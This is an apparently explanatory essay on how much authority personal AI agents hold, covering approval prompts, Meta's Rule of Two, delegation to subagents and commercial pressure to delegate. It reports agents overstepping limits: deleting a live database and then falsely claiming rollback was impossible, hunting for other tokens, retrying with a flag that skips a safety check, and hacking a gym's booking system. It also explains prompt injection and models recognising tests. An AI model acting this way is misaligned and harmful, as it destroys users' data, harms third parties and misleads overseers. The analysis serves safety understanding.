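- It processes untrustworthy inputs, such as web pages or email from strangers.
- It has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

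An agent that needs to process untrusted content, access private data, and change things or communicate externally must have supervision, through human approval or another reliable check. This rule is a defence against prompt injection, which Meta considers an unsolved weakness of all language models. An agent with all three powers could read a spam email, follow its hidden instructions to collect private messages, and send them to the attacker. Removing any one of these powers prevents this attack, even if nobody recognises it.

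Each way of following the rule makes the agent less useful. The tenant's assistant could read every email and the lease but leave the sending to the tenant, who would then have to be available for each reply. It could read private files and send messages but open only messages from people the tenant trusts, so it would miss an offer from a new letting agent. Or it could search listings and fill in enquiry forms without access to the mailbox or the lease. The tenant could leave that version running overnight, but it wouldn't know when the current lease ends unless the tenant typed in the date.

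An agent can sometimes switch between these arrangements. Meta suggests that an agent could start by searching the internet, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. This works for a research report, which needs outside information first and private information later, but it works poorly for a negotiation because each new email from the landlord would bring in untrusted text again.

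The rule also permits some dangerous combinations. *New prompt injection papers* (Willison, 2025) explains that Meta based the rule partly on the "lethal trifecta", an earlier idea of the programmer Simon Willison. Willison later added that an agent with untrustworthy input and the power to change things can do harm even without private data. For example, the assistant that fills in enquiry forms could follow a planted instruction to book thirty viewings. Meta notes that the rule doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes, or against a user who blindly confirms a warning.

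Meta expected that agents working in the background would fit the rule poorly, and planned research on oversight agents that could take over approval from people. Meta's Muse can read incoming email, see private data and send messages, so it seems to have all three powers the rule covers. If so, the Sentinel would have to be the "reliable means of validation" that the rule requires.

### When agents delegate to other agents

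On a long task, a main agent, or orchestrator, often divides the work among subagents, and authority can grow without anyone deciding that it should. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes an orchestrator that gives a subagent only a partial description of the user's task. The subagent then calls a tool with a credential that identifies the software it runs on but not the user. If that credential allows changes to documents, a subagent asked only to summarise them can also rewrite them.

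The user's intentions can get lost too. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "zone of indifference" from research on organisations, where it means the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without thinking critically. If every agent in a chain has a wide zone, each one passes a small misunderstanding on to the next. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to question an ambiguous request or ask a person to verify it, even when it breaks no rule. That would bring back some of the interruptions that auto mode removes.

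Several designs cap each subagent's permissions at those of its parent because, as *Bounded Agents* (2026) points out, recording who delegated to whom doesn't limit the authority passed along. *DelegateGuard* (2026) requires each handover to keep or narrow the purpose, the kinds of data, the operations, and the places where results may go, and to reduce the number of further handovers allowed. An agent with two handovers left can appoint a subagent with one left, which can appoint a final one with none.

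In the paper's example, an orchestrator is allowed to summarise confidential contracts and send the results to the user or to internal systems. It appoints a subagent to format the summary and permits it to send the summary only to the user. If the orchestrator tries to add an outside web address to the subagent's permissions, the software blocks this before the subagent receives any work.

If every handover follows such a rule, no subagent can end up with more authority than the user granted at the start. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) proves this one handover at a time. If B's permissions are all among A's, and C's are all among B's, then C's are all among A's, and the same argument extends to a chain of any length. The proof requires software to check the actual permissions at every step, not just a general label such as "email access". These checks are fast, taking about 0.22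 milliseconds per handover in one system the paper cites, or about two milliseconds for ten handovers. Describing the task is harder, and *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* notes that researchers haven't settled how to define a task's scope precisely enough for software while keeping it understandable to users.

The proof also doesn't rule out harmful combinations, such as *Bounded Agents*' example of reading documents and sending email. Splitting these between subagents doesn't help if the one that reads documents can pass their contents to the one that sends email. The Rule of Two would therefore have to apply to the whole team of agents, and a team that does useful work is quite likely to have all three powers.

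Auto mode's classifier reviews a subagent's assignment before the subagent starts, each action that needs review while it works, and the whole job at the end. The first check is necessary because the subagent receives the orchestrator's instruction in place of a message from the user, so anything in that instruction looks authorised. If the final check finds a problem, the orchestrator still gets the subagent's report, with a security warning attached. Anthropic also warns against trusting a subagent's report more than a web page just because it comes from one's own agent, since the subagent may have read something malicious.

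Stopping a team of agents takes more care than stopping one. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes subagents that keep running unseen after someone stops the agent that launched them. It recommends passing the stop signal down to subagents and having software recheck authority at each privileged action, particularly after a delay. Without those controls, a tenant who cancels a flat search at noon could still hear from letting agents that a subagent contacted at one o'clock.

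## What goes wrong when an assistant has too much authority?

In most of the best-documented accidents, the agent was working on something its user had asked for, and nobody had attacked it. It had enough access to do damage, and often the only safeguard was an instruction that the software didn't enforce.

Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous:

- It overreaches. The agent understands the user's goal but goes further than the user would allow, for example by using a password it happened to find.
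- It makes an honest mistake about consequences, such as taking a shared database for a test copy.
- An attacker uses prompt injection, planting instructions in a file, web page or tool result that turn the agent from its user's task to the attacker's.
- The model is misaligned and pursues a goal of its own.

Users and developers have described many cases of overreach and honest mistakes in commercial products. Security researchers can demonstrate prompt injection, but it played no known part in the most famous accidents, which involved Replit, OpenClaw and Muse. Anthropic wrote in March 2026 that it did not see agents pursuing their own goals in practice.

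### Overreach at Anthropic

Anthropic keeps an internal log of its agents' misbehaviour. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches from a remote code repository. Another uploaded an engineer's GitHub login token to an internal computing cluster. A third tried to change the structure of a live database. Anthropic attributes all three incidents to agents taking initiative in ways the user didn't intend.

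In an example that Anthropic adapted from the log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches in the remote repository, picked out those that matched a pattern and deleted them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. The agent had authority over both, so the outcome depended on how it interpreted a vague request. An approval prompt would probably have helped if it had listed the branches and made clear that they were remote.

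An approval prompt might have helped less with the login token. Anyone who holds such a token can act as the engineer on GitHub, but the engineer could easily have missed it in a long command, especially since the destination was inside the company. The database case is more straightforward, because a careful engineer would have refused the change if the prompt had shown that it affected a live database.

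In other examples, an agent ran into a limit and looked for a way around it. One agent's login failed partway through a task, so it searched configuration files for other tokens. Another tried to release software, failed a safety check, and tried again with an option that skips the check. Both had more authority in practice than anyone meant to give them. An agent that can find a credential can do whatever the credential allows, even if the owner created it for another job.

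### The Replit deletion

Replit sells a coding agent that builds and runs applications. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software community SaaStr, was using it during a code freeze, when nothing is supposed to change, and the agent deleted the live database. According to Lemkin's posts, which LatestLY reproduces, it then reported that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version, but the rollback worked.

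California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* quotes the agent's apology: "I violated your explicit trust and instructions". The apology is poor evidence of why the agent deleted the database, because a language model can write a convincing apology without any record of why it acted, and this agent had also been wrong about the rollback. It may have run the command without recognising that it would affect live data, which would make the deletion a mistake rather than deliberate overreach.

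The agent was still developing the application, yet it could write to the live database, and the code freeze seems to have been only an instruction. An approval prompt would have helped if it had warned that the command would empty the live database, but if it had shown only the command, Lemkin might well have approved it.

Replit mostly responded by changing what the agent could access. Fortune (2025) reports that the company began separating development databases from live ones automatically, improved its rollback system and built a planning-only mode that lets users work with the agent without risking live code. The data survived because the company had backups. The false report about the rollback could have done more lasting harm than the deletion, because a user who believes that data is gone for good may not try to restore it.

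### Mistakes about consequences

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers. In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected it to a primary email inbox. TechBriefly (2026) reports that Yue asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". The agent had followed this arrangement for weeks on a small test inbox, but on the larger one it deleted more than 200 emails.

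Çıtak (2026), in *Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent*, attributes the failure to context compaction. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so when a conversation gets too long, the harness replaces the older parts with a summary. The larger inbox triggered this, and the summary left out the instruction to ask first. Claude Code can lose a user's "don't push" instruction the same way. This doesn't quite fit Anthropic's description of an honest mistake, because the agent may have understood what deleting an email does, but it no longer had the information that it needed permission.

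TechBriefly reports that Yue tried to stop the agent from a phone but couldn't, and had to rush to the computer it was running on. Accounts differ on how much damage the agent did. AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* page, which is based on a single report, lists an attempted deletion despite repeated commands to stop.

An approval prompt would almost certainly have prevented this. Yue had in effect asked for one, but an instruction to ask is much weaker than software that blocks every deletion until the user agrees, because compaction can't remove a rule stored outside the conversation. Letting the agent label emails but not delete them would have worked even better, since Yue only wanted suggestions.

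Trying the agent on a low-stakes test inbox first was a sensible precaution, but it didn't expose the problem. The test inbox was too small to trigger the compaction that caused the failure.

Other mistakes involve the wrong target. In another example from Anthropic's log, a user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent tried to cancel the job with the most similar name, even though that job could have belonged to somebody else. In August 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, a variable collision (two uses of one name in a program) led Claude to delete a developer's personal files. Asking the developer to approve the command might not have helped. If the command referred to the folder by the variable's name, it would have looked the same whether it pointed to a test folder or to 700 GB of personal files.

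### What Meta's staff saw Muse do

Some of the failures that Meta's employees reported in Muse don't fit any of the four causes. *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (Paul, 2026) describes more than two dozen internal posts that Reuters reviewed, many from a group where staff report problems to the team building the agent.

One employee's Muse reminded her to answer her sister on Signal, an encrypted messaging app that she said she had never given it access to. A colleague found that Muse's default setup included permission to read notifications on Android phones. Reuters then tried to reproduce this with staff from Signal and the AI Now Institute, a research non-profit. When asked to read Signal messages, Muse got them from notifications on Android and through accessibility and screenshot tools on a Mac. An iPhone blocked the same requests.

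Muse is supposed to reach other services through connectors that the user chooses, but this limit failed because a broad permission from the initial setup covered the same information. Meta's spokesperson told Reuters that Muse can access other apps only through permissions people explicitly grant, but someone who allows an agent to see notifications may not realise that these include the text of private messages. Users therefore can't rely on their list of connected accounts to know what Muse can read. A prompt that named Signal before Muse first read from it would have let this employee decide whether to allow it.

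*'An extreme privacy violation'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that another employee's Muse booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission. The agent evidently had the authority to spend money and did not have to check first. An approval prompt would have been most useful in this case, and it could have shown the price, dates and refund policy on one screen.

The employee who used Muse for fishing weather received two bank balances in the middle of a chat. He had never discussed banking with it and feared that the balances were someone else's. Reuters couldn't establish whether they were real. Meta says many such messages were hallucinations, meaning that the model made them up, and that it has dealt with them. A member of Meta's Superintelligence team told colleagues that built-in prompts push Muse to contact users between sessions, and that it appeared to invent something to say. Approval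 prompts would not have helped, because Muse took no action that a user could have refused. Anthropic's four causes describe a coding agent's actions and don't cover an assistant that tells its user something false.

### How prompt injection works

A language model receives its user's request and any page it reads in the same form, as text. Developers can label the sources and train the model to obey only some of them, but the model still has to identify which sentences are instructions. An attacker can therefore try to instruct an agent by placing text where the agent will read it.

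The damage depends on what else the agent can do. The danger is greatest when one agent reads outside content, has access to private data and can send that data to the attacker. Meta's Rule of Two reflects this risk.

Attacks that rarely succeed are still a problem because they are easy to repeat. If an attacker sends one planted email to a million people and 0.5% of their agents obey it, the attacker has hijacked 5,000 agents. Those agents could be worth a lot to the attacker if they have full access to email, but they are nearly worthless if they can only read a single newsletter folder, even though the model resists attacks equally well in both cases.

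Developers have considerably reduced the success rate of attacks. According to VentureBeat's summary of Anthropic's figures from May 2026, 31.5% of attempted attacks on a browser agent running Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded without additional safeguards, compared with 50.7% for the earlier Sonnet 4.6. With safeguards, the figure for Opus 4.8 was 0.5%. Most of the protection therefore came from the software around the model, and a company that builds its own agent on the same model doesn't necessarily get that protection.

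Claude Opus 5 did better still, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (July 24, 2026), the company's report on its tests of the model. The Decoder reports that attackers failed in all 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% against Opus 4.8. Zero successes in 129 scenarios is still consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%, assuming real attackers would try similar things. Anthropic has released several models since July, so these figures don't describe its newest products.

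OpenAI's figures are hard to compare with these. Its tests of GPT-5.5 covered only known attacks on connectors, as VentureBeat points out, and real attackers can invent new ones. For GPT-5.6, TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports low failure rates for attacks made directly through chat but higher rates for those that come through tools and outside content. A personal assistant mostly faces the second kind, since its user has little reason to attack it. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

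Attackers can also take over an agent without deceiving the model. *Meta patched Muse's zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility* (Columbus, 2026) describes a flaw that the security researcher Patrick Wardle found in Muse's Mac app. Malicious software already on the computer could change a hidden setting and capture the token that controls the agent. The software needed no special permissions of its own, because the user had already granted many to Muse. Wardle used a compromised session to get the location of a linked iPhone. Meta fixed the app within a day.

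### A model with its own goals

Mistakes alone could explain the accidents at Replit, in Yue's inbox and among Meta's staff. But a misaligned agent with a hidden goal could also delete a database, and a list of its actions might look just like a list of mistakes. The evidence about misalignment therefore comes mainly from developers' own tests.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the expected harm from known misalignment is low and that severe misalignment across many situations, hidden from the company, is very unlikely. After Anthropic's models broke into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests, its September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the company's alignment risk rating from very low to low.

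Models are also getting better at recognising tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that in 43% of audit transcripts, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and that this seemed to shape a choice it made. The figure for Opus 5 was 32%. cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't estimate how much this changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. If models behave better when they detect a test, audits make them look safer than they are.

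For someone deciding whether to let an assistant manage their email, the danger that it will misread an instruction is still much better documented than the danger that it has a hidden goal. Some precautions guard against both. For example, an assistant without the ability to delete email can't delete it because of a misread instruction or a hidden goal.

### People who never agreed

The sister on Signal is a third party, someone who is affected by an agent but is neither its user nor its developer. Signal's encryption protects a message as it travels between two phones, but an agent on the receiving phone can read the message once it appears there. The sister had no say in this and probably didn't know Muse was on that phone.

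*Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users* (Krištopaitytė, 2026) warns that Muse's memory could include information about users' friends, family and contacts, who can't opt out. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Meta's Muse AI surprises users* points out that, by default, Meta also trains its models on people's interactions with Muse. Those interactions can presumably include things other people wrote.

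An agent can also waste other people's time. Matt Robb asked Muse to sell a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Muse negotiated with a buyer, agreed to a price that Robb thought was bad, gave out his home address and arranged a pickup. It didn't tell Robb that anyone was coming, so the buyer drove for half an hour and left angry, without the keyboard. Sood (2026), in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, notes that it was unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions or used authority Robb had already given it. In either case, asking Robb before sharing his address would have protected both the buyer and Robb, who had his own reason to refuse the sale.

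An agent with too much authority may harm other people in ways that benefit its user. In August 2026, an OpenClaw agent that was supposed to book a gym class reportedly hacked the booking system and removed another person from the waiting list (Bonk, 2026, *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system*). Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system* reports that it was trying to move its user up the list. Most users would presumably refuse if an approval prompt spelled this out. But the person approving is the one who benefits, and the prompt might say only "secure a place in the 6 p.m. class", which would sound harmless. The gym's software is better placed to protect the other members, by refusing to let one customer cancel another's place.

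Employers can also be third parties. Columbus explains that an employee can connect a work email account to Muse, which shows the employee a record of its actions but offers the company's security staff no equivalent view. Some company controls detect the standard sign-in grants that link one service to another, but pasting in an API key, a kind of password for software, creates no such grant. VentureBeat didn't test Muse inside a managed company network, so other controls may catch the connection. If they don't, customers whose details are in that mailbox depend on one employee's decision, which the company doesn't know about.

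### What incident reports leave out

People report accidents when something about them is striking. Fortune (2026) describes Yue as the most talked-about person at Meta for a day, and an accountant who lost 200 emails would probably not have drawn that attention. Journalists don't write about the weeks when the same agent handled the test inbox properly. Employees use Meta's feedback group to report problems, so its posts are bound to make Muse look worse than a random sample of Muse's work would.

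The number of incidents also means little without knowing how much people use the assistant. Paul reports that people had downloaded Muse more than 10 million times and that around a quarter of those who set up accounts return each day. If every download led to an account, that would be about 2.5 million daily users. If one in 100,000 of them suffered a serious mistake each day, there would be 25 cases a day, or 750 a month, although any one user would expect to go centuries without one. We can't tell from Reuters' two dozen posts whether the true rate is higher or lower, because the posts come from Meta's own staff and nobody has published how many employees use Muse or how often.

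Selective reporting can also make agents look safer than they are. The employee found out that Muse had read her sister's message only because Muse mentioned it. If an agent reads private messages and never mentions them, its user doesn't know there is anything to report, and the people who wrote the messages know even less. Deletions and unwanted purchases are much easier to notice, so they are probably overrepresented in public reports.

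Incident reports are better evidence of how a limit can fail than of how often it does. One reproducible case is enough to show that permission to read notifications exposes Signal messages. Showing how many users this affects would require data from the companies, which would have to look for cases that nobody complained about.

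## What pushes developers to delegate more?

An assistant that only gives advice can't send the wrong email or empty a bank account. People debated whether developers would settle for such assistants well before language models could use tools, and they discussed most of the commercial pressures that Muse and dots face today.

### Tools that leave the action to people

Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, proposed that even very advanced AI could work like Google Maps. Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, was criticising a research institute that expected such AI to be an agent with goals. Google Maps, which Karnofsky called a tool, scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. Tools and agents both calculate which action would best serve some aim, but a tool shows the result to a person,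 whereas an agent carries out the action. Programmers can usually separate the calculation from the step that carries out the action, so they can leave that step out.

Karnofsky allowed for some delegation. A tool that needed more data could explain what it would collect and why, and people could drop particular reviews once experience showed that its proposals were sound. Companies now talk in similar terms about giving agents more authority as they prove reliable.

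Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, objected that advice can be dangerous too. If a system recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people may have to take the claim on faith. Asking the system to choose advice that people find understandable or pleasing creates new problems, because the system may then select for what persuades them. A tenant who can't judge an assistant's reasoning gains little from sending the message personally.

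Yudkowsky also disputed the idea that software naturally makes suggestions. A computer doesn't ask its owner before reallocating memory, and a car doesn't ask before changing its fuel mix. We mostly notice the software that interacts with us, which makes asking look more common than it is. Yudkowsky argued that in most cases, getting human advice is too burdensome or adds too little. This matches the earlier formula for approval prompts, in which asking is worthwhile only when p × r × L exceeds c.

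Almost any program could stop and show its plan to a person, as Karnofsky wrote, but that is compatible with the claim that most programs don't. The important disagreement is about what happens to programs whose mistakes have serious consequences.

### Why Gwern expected agents to win

Gwern Branwen (2016), in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argued that competition would favour agents even if tools were safer. Customers and developers want agents because people would rather have a task done for them than be told how to do it.

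One argument for delegating more is speed. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, says that speeding up one step of a process helps less and less as the other steps come to take up most of the time. If a person accounts for half the time a trading system takes to decide, even an infinitely fast computer can only double the system's speed. In general, if the person takes a share h of the total time, a faster machine can speed up the system by a factor of at most 1/h.

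Most of the delay in using a personal assistant comes from waiting for the user to see the approval prompt. Suppose an assistant needs 10 minutes to find and prepare a booking, and its user takes three hours to notice the prompt. Making the assistant ten times faster shortens the whole process from 190 minutes to 181, while removing the prompt shortens it to 10. As assistants get faster, the prompt accounts for a larger share of the delay, which gives developers more reason to remove it. The time saved matters for concert tickets that are about to sell out, but very little for a kettle that will arrive on the same day either way.

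People can also make the result worse. In "advanced chess", human players team up with chess programs. Grandmasters at first chose most moves themselves and used the programs to catch blunders. Later, players who weren't grandmasters did well by choosing among the programs' suggestions. By about 2007, according to Gwern, human errors such as clicking on the wrong square increasingly decided games. This matches the case in the off-switch game where the human blocks so many good actions that the robot does better alone. But chess has one agreed goal, so a program can know better than its partner how to reach it. An assistant can't know better than the tenant whether the tenant would like to move.

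The more original part of the argument is that a system that chooses its own data can learn much faster than one that gets whatever data people happen to supply. Suppose it has to find the cut-off on a scale from 0 to 1 at which a "no" turns into a "yes". With randomly chosen examples, it needs roughly 100 to locate the cut-off to within 1%. If it can pick each example, it tests the middle of the remaining range every time and needs about seven. To get within 0.1%, it needs roughly 1,000 random examples or ten chosen ones. Gwern's best-known case is AlphaGo, which began by predicting human players' moves in Go and became superhuman only by playing against itself.

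Gwern adds a short proof that an agent can always match a tool, because it can choose to only communicate. The proof assumes the agent has enough data to learn when to hold back. The accidents with Replit and Muse suggest that this is a large assumption.

The learning argument is also a weaker reason to delegate authority than it seems. Most of Gwern's examples are choices a system makes during its own computation or training, such as which part of an image to examine or which example to study next. These choices make a model more capable without requiring access to anyone's mailbox. A developer can let a model act freely in a million simulated errands, then sell it inside an assistant that asks before sending anything. An assistant that asks and then acts still sees how the landlord replied. It also learns which proposals its user refused, information an unsupervised agent never gets.

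*Tools want to become agents* describes another way that a tool that gives advice can end up acting. Someone who asks a tool for the best plan wants a plan that makes good use of the available resources, which include the tool itself. If a tenant asks how to keep track of new listings for a month, the best answer may be "let me check them every morning."

### Drexler's alternative

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) accepted that AI would become extremely capable but denied that this required a single all-purpose agent. Drexler described a growing collection of services, each with a bounded task, that together could do everything such an agent could. One service would develop new ones. Some services could themselves be agents, unlike Karnofsky's tools, which never act.

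Drexler separates tactical decisions from strategic ones when he discusses competition. In missile defence or high-frequency trading, whoever waits for a person to decide loses, so people will hand those decisions to AI systems. Strategic decisions have higher stakes and less clear criteria, but they usually leave time to think. A system that can make an excellent decision can also suggest excellent options, so a person loses little by keeping the final choice. People can also approve a strategy in advance that includes very fast responses, as governments do with nuclear weapons.

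For the tenant, deciding whether to stay or move is strategic, and finding thirty comparable rents is tactical. Anthropic's coding data fit this division fairly well, since users made most of the planning decisions and left most of the execution to Claude.

The weak point is how people choose among the options. Drexler suggests that someone under time pressure could scan a list of excellent options and make "a quick, gut choice". That works only if all the options are excellent, which the person was supposed to check. Yan's participants also chose quickly, and they approved much of the overreach.

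### Which premises can anyone check?

The positions rest on different premises, and some are much easier to test than others:

- **Software can separate recommending from acting.** Karnofsky needs this, and every approval prompt confirms it for individual actions. It becomes less clear over long tasks, where searching and reading are already actions.
- **A person's review costs more than it saves.** Yudkowsky and Gwern need this to be true of most tasks. Researchers can measure it for one task at a time, and the answer depends on how costly the mistakes are.
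- **Acting improves learning.** Gwern has good evidence for this in training. It doesn't tell us whether products that skip approval learn more than products that ask.
- **Customers prefer agents that ask less.** Sales figures bear on this only weakly, because rival products also differ in price, quality and advertising.
- **People keep the decisions they care about.** Drexler needs this, and settings and usage records could show whether they do.

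Nobody can yet check whether any of this will hold for systems far more capable than people, the kind Karnofsky, Yudkowsky and Drexler mainly had in mind. But the market for personal agents is now large enough to test the commercial part.

### The race between Muse and dots

OpenAI has been moving from answering users' questions to carrying out tasks for them. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) presented a version of ChatGPT that could use its own computer to plan a Japanese breakfast for four and buy the ingredients. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work, an agent built to finish the job* describes a later product that can work on a project for hours and produce finished documents.

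Meta launched Muse for adults in the US on September 8, 2026. It told them that once they shared a goal, Muse would help make a plan and then advance the work "on its own", according to ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026). OpenAI announced dots on September 29. TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026) reports that Pro and Business Premium subscribers got their first dot at no extra charge. The Plus tier, which got dots in December, costs $20 a month, according to *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users* (Bonifacic, 2026). Competitors include Grok Bot and, according to Fortune, an agent from the startup Instinct.

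Muse grew quickly. In Meta's *Third Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said on October 21 that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set it up. Shopping was the most common use, at more than a quarter of users, and their average purchase was over $200. In the first week, Meta had to ask the payment company Stripe to raise credit limits.

These figures come from a chief executive talking to investors, and six weeks is too short to show whether people will keep using the product. But the figures do show that millions of people will give a new agent access to their finances if it is free and easy to set up. There doesn't seem to be a public count of dots users.

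Advice is still far more popular. ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, of whom nearly 100 million were paying at the end of September, according to Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026). OpenAI says many users compare products and decide what to buy with ChatGPT. Until November, nearly all of them had to complete the purchase themselves. Used this way, ChatGPT is a tool in Karnofsky's sense, and its audience is more than a hundred times the size of Muse's.

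### What approval prompts cost

The best-supported reason for giving agents more authority is that answering prompts takes up people's time. In OpenAI's illustrative figures for Codex, automated review cuts the number of questions a user has to answer from 720 to 3. At the pace of Yan's participants, eight seconds per question, answering them would take 24 seconds instead of 96 minutes. Anthropic also built its sandbox and auto mode partly to reduce prompts, so we know this is a motive for developers of coding agents.

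There is less evidence about personal assistants. Voorhees didn't mind a new dot's permission requests. Someone who uses an assistant for ten errands a week may never see enough requests to resent them. The pressure should grow as people give their assistants more to do, but that is an inference from evidence about coding.

### Work that nobody asked for

An assistant can notice things on its own only if it already has permission to look. To find a forgotten invoice while its user is asleep, for example, it needs standing permission to read the user's files before anyone knows the invoice is there. Both companies promote their agents on this ability. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes an agent that "proactively helps people meet their goals", and Zuckerberg has written that everyone's agent will work around the clock.

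Proactive work requires standing permission only to read information. TechSpot reports that OpenAI gives dots read-only tools for unrequested research, and that these tools can't control a browser. So the evidence shows that proactive assistants need broad access, but not that they need to act without asking.

One could still plausibly lead to the other. Suppose a dot finds at 11 p.m. that a store will refund $300 if the user claims by midnight. The user is asleep and doesn't answer the prompt, so the money is lost. After a few such cases, some users would want a rule that lets the dot claim refunds by itself, and a company that offered one could advertise how much it had saved people. The rule would be sensible, because claiming a refund rarely does harm. The risk is that permission to claim refunds becomes permission to handle the user's accounts, because the broader permission is easier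 to set up.

### Revenue from finished work

Zuckerberg told investors that Meta plans to charge businesses a fee on the transactions Muse helps bring about, and that most people should get Muse free. People who want the most advanced models or heavier use will pay for a subscription, as will some businesses. He expects Muse eventually to bring in more per user than Meta's other apps, which already earn several hundred dollars a year from each American user.

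Meta hasn't said what the fee will be, but a guess shows how many purchases this plan could require. Suppose the fee is 3%, so Meta earns $6 on a $200 purchase. If 2.5 million people each make one such purchase a month, Meta earns $180 million a year. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*, puts Meta's advertising revenue at $63.1 billion for the third quarter, so $180 million is about six hours of advertising revenue. To earn $300 a year from a user in fees alone, Meta would need that person to spend $10,000 through Muse, or make roughly one $200 purchase a week. Even at a 10% fee, the user would need to make fifteen $200 purchases a year.

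Few people would want to supervise all of those purchases closely, so a company with this plan has a reason to make each one easier, and asking the user less often is an obvious way to do that. The fee also puts Meta's interest at odds with the user's, because Meta loses its fee when a prompt saves someone money by making them realise that they don't need a second kettle.

That incentive has limits. If a bad purchase earns Meta $6 but losing a customer costs it $300 in future revenue, bad purchases lose Meta money when they drive away more than one in fifty affected users. A refund may also cancel the fee. The incentive is therefore strongest for purchases that users mildly regret but don't return.

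Fees could also bias what the agent recommends. Osmonbekov points out that if customers leave browsing to Muse, Meta gains influence over which sellers they discover. Such a bias would be the b in the earlier model of delegation, and users can't easily measure it. It would affect the agent's advice as well as its actions, so an approval prompt protects users only if they look for alternatives. There is no evidence so far that Muse favours sellers who pay.

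OpenAI also wants to complete more purchases. Inquisitr reports that Chaya Nayak, its product lead for monetisation and payments, said that when people find something they are excited to buy, "we want to be able to get them through to that endpoint". This is OpenAI's second attempt. Its first, Instant Checkout, launched in the fall of 2025 but didn't succeed despite the revenue incentive, and OpenAI soon moved away from it.

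OpenAI has also been open about its plan for users to delegate whole purchases. Reuters' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Letting AI Agents Pay for Purchases* (2026) reports that the company expects users to do this eventually, though the statement Steele quotes is more careful: "we expect users to be able to". Even so, OpenAI describes the approval step as something to get past over time, so it probably doesn't regard the step as a permanent part of the design.

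Replacing paid work creates a similar incentive. Suppose a task takes an employee one hour at $40, and an agent does it for $5. If the employee spends 15 minutes reviewing the result, the employer saves $25. Without the review, the employer saves $35, or 40% more, before counting the cost of mistakes. Skipping the review saves money if the mistakes the employee would have caught cost less than $10 per task on average. In that case the employer and the agent's seller both have a reason to want less review, because the seller can charge more when buyers save more. This inference fits the way OpenAI markets ChatGPT Work, but it doesn't show that any company removed a safeguard to charge more.

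### Scores for finishing alone

Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks, and many agent benchmarks measure how many tasks a model finishes. If nobody is available to answer questions during the test, a model that stops to ask one fails the task.

Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, 20 of them with ambiguous instructions, and two models both complete the other 80. The model that guesses on the ambiguous tasks gets half of them right and scores 90, while the model that stops to ask about them scores 80. Now suppose real users give both models the same tasks, a wrong guess costs $50 and a question costs 50 cents. The guessing model costs its users $500 and the asking model costs them $10. The benchmark ranks the two in the wrong order because it has no simulated user to answer questions and doesn't deduct points for wrong guesses.

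A developer who trains a model to score high on the end-to-end measure of autonomy in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* could well end up with one that rarely stops. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the companion site to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Yudkowsky co-wrote, makes the stronger argument that training AI to be more effective tends to make it behave more like an agent, whatever its developers intend.

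In a recent case consistent with pressure from benchmarks, OpenAI delayed its model GPT-6.1 Astra the day before it announced dots. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at the company, said the model had become more persistent at completing tasks and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised actions. Benchmarks may not have caused the persistence, since users also like persistent agents. A company can also test a model without approval prompts and sell it with many. That benchmarks affect how products ask for approval is therefore a guess, and a weaker one than that revenue does.

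### More agents than one person can follow

Suppose an agent asks one question every ten minutes and each question takes a minute to answer. A person with one agent spends a tenth of their time answering questions. With five agents they spend half their time, and with ten they spend all of it. To run twenty, they have to let the agents ask less often or have another agent answer for them.

Grok Bot already lets people run several agents, and OpenAI told Voorhees that it plans to allow multiple dots. Voorhees would like a head dot that coordinates the others and carries messages between teams. The user would then talk mostly to one agent about work that many agents had done. In coding, where people already run agents in parallel, automated review has replaced many of the prompts.

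Meta wants a much larger network, and Zuckerberg told investors that billions of Muses could get more done by working together. Meta is also working with Shopify, Walmart and others on the Personal Agent Protocol, a standard for how a customer's agent should deal with a shop's. With so many agents, approving every step is impractical, but people can still approve the result. If a tenant's assistant exchanges five messages about flats with each of forty letting agencies' agents, the tenant won't approve all 200 messages but could still approve the one viewing or deposit that comes out of them.

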